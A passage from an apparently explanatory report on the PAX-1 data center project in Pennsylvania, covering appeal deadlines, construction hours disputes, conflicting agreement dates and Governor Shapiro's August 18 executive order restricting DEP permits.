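The first two cases show why deadlines and the choice of forum matter. Opponents in Middlesex generally had 30 days from the township's formal decision to appeal the September approval, so the deadline for a new appeal had probably passed by mid-October. The Muncy ruling is more encouraging for opponents, but it only lets that case proceed.

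### Construction and the state permits

Work on the site began before the September vote. Crews had built a gravel yard for equipment by February, and blasting began in the spring. At the end of July, the contractor told the township that the project was on schedule or slightly ahead. Blasting had paused, and crews were demolishing barns and crushing concrete from the abandoned housing development.

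Jody Shivell, who lives next to the site, said work ran from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., six days a week, and asked for shorter hours. Neiderer said the zoning ordinance allows construction from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. Earlier that month, the zoning officer had said no ordinance limited construction hours. Either way, the township couldn't make the crews start later.

David Sanko, who heads the state association of township supervisors, told Spotlight PA (2026) that local officials can feel pressure to approve a project once construction has begun. In the main agreement, dated September 2, the developer still planned to start building the Phase 1A improvements before that phase's final plan was approved. The August draft of the benefits agreement describes Phase 1A as already having final approval, so one of the documents must be wrong.

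Governor Josh Shapiro tried to change that sequence with an executive order on August 18. Under it, the state's environmental agency, DEP, can consider permits only for data centers whose developers make a binding commitment to his requirements, according to Pennsylvania Governor's Office (2026). The order also removes data centers from the state's fast-track permit program. DEP can review an application but won't issue the permit until the project has all its local land use approvals, The Allegheny Front reported.

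The order matters most for PAX-1's second and third campuses, which still needed final plans after September. It probably doesn't undo permits DEP had already issued. Shapiro said he was targeting speculative developers without a cloud-computing company lined up, and PAX-1 has no publicly named tenant.

The developer's schedule is tight. It advertises that power will first be available in the second quarter of 2027, and Ross told the supervisors in March that the substation would connect to the grid during a planned outage in June 2027. That left less than ten months after the September vote to finish the first buildings. A court order that stopped work for even one season could make the developer miss the June date, which gives it a reason to settle with the challengers on issues like noise limits or working hours.
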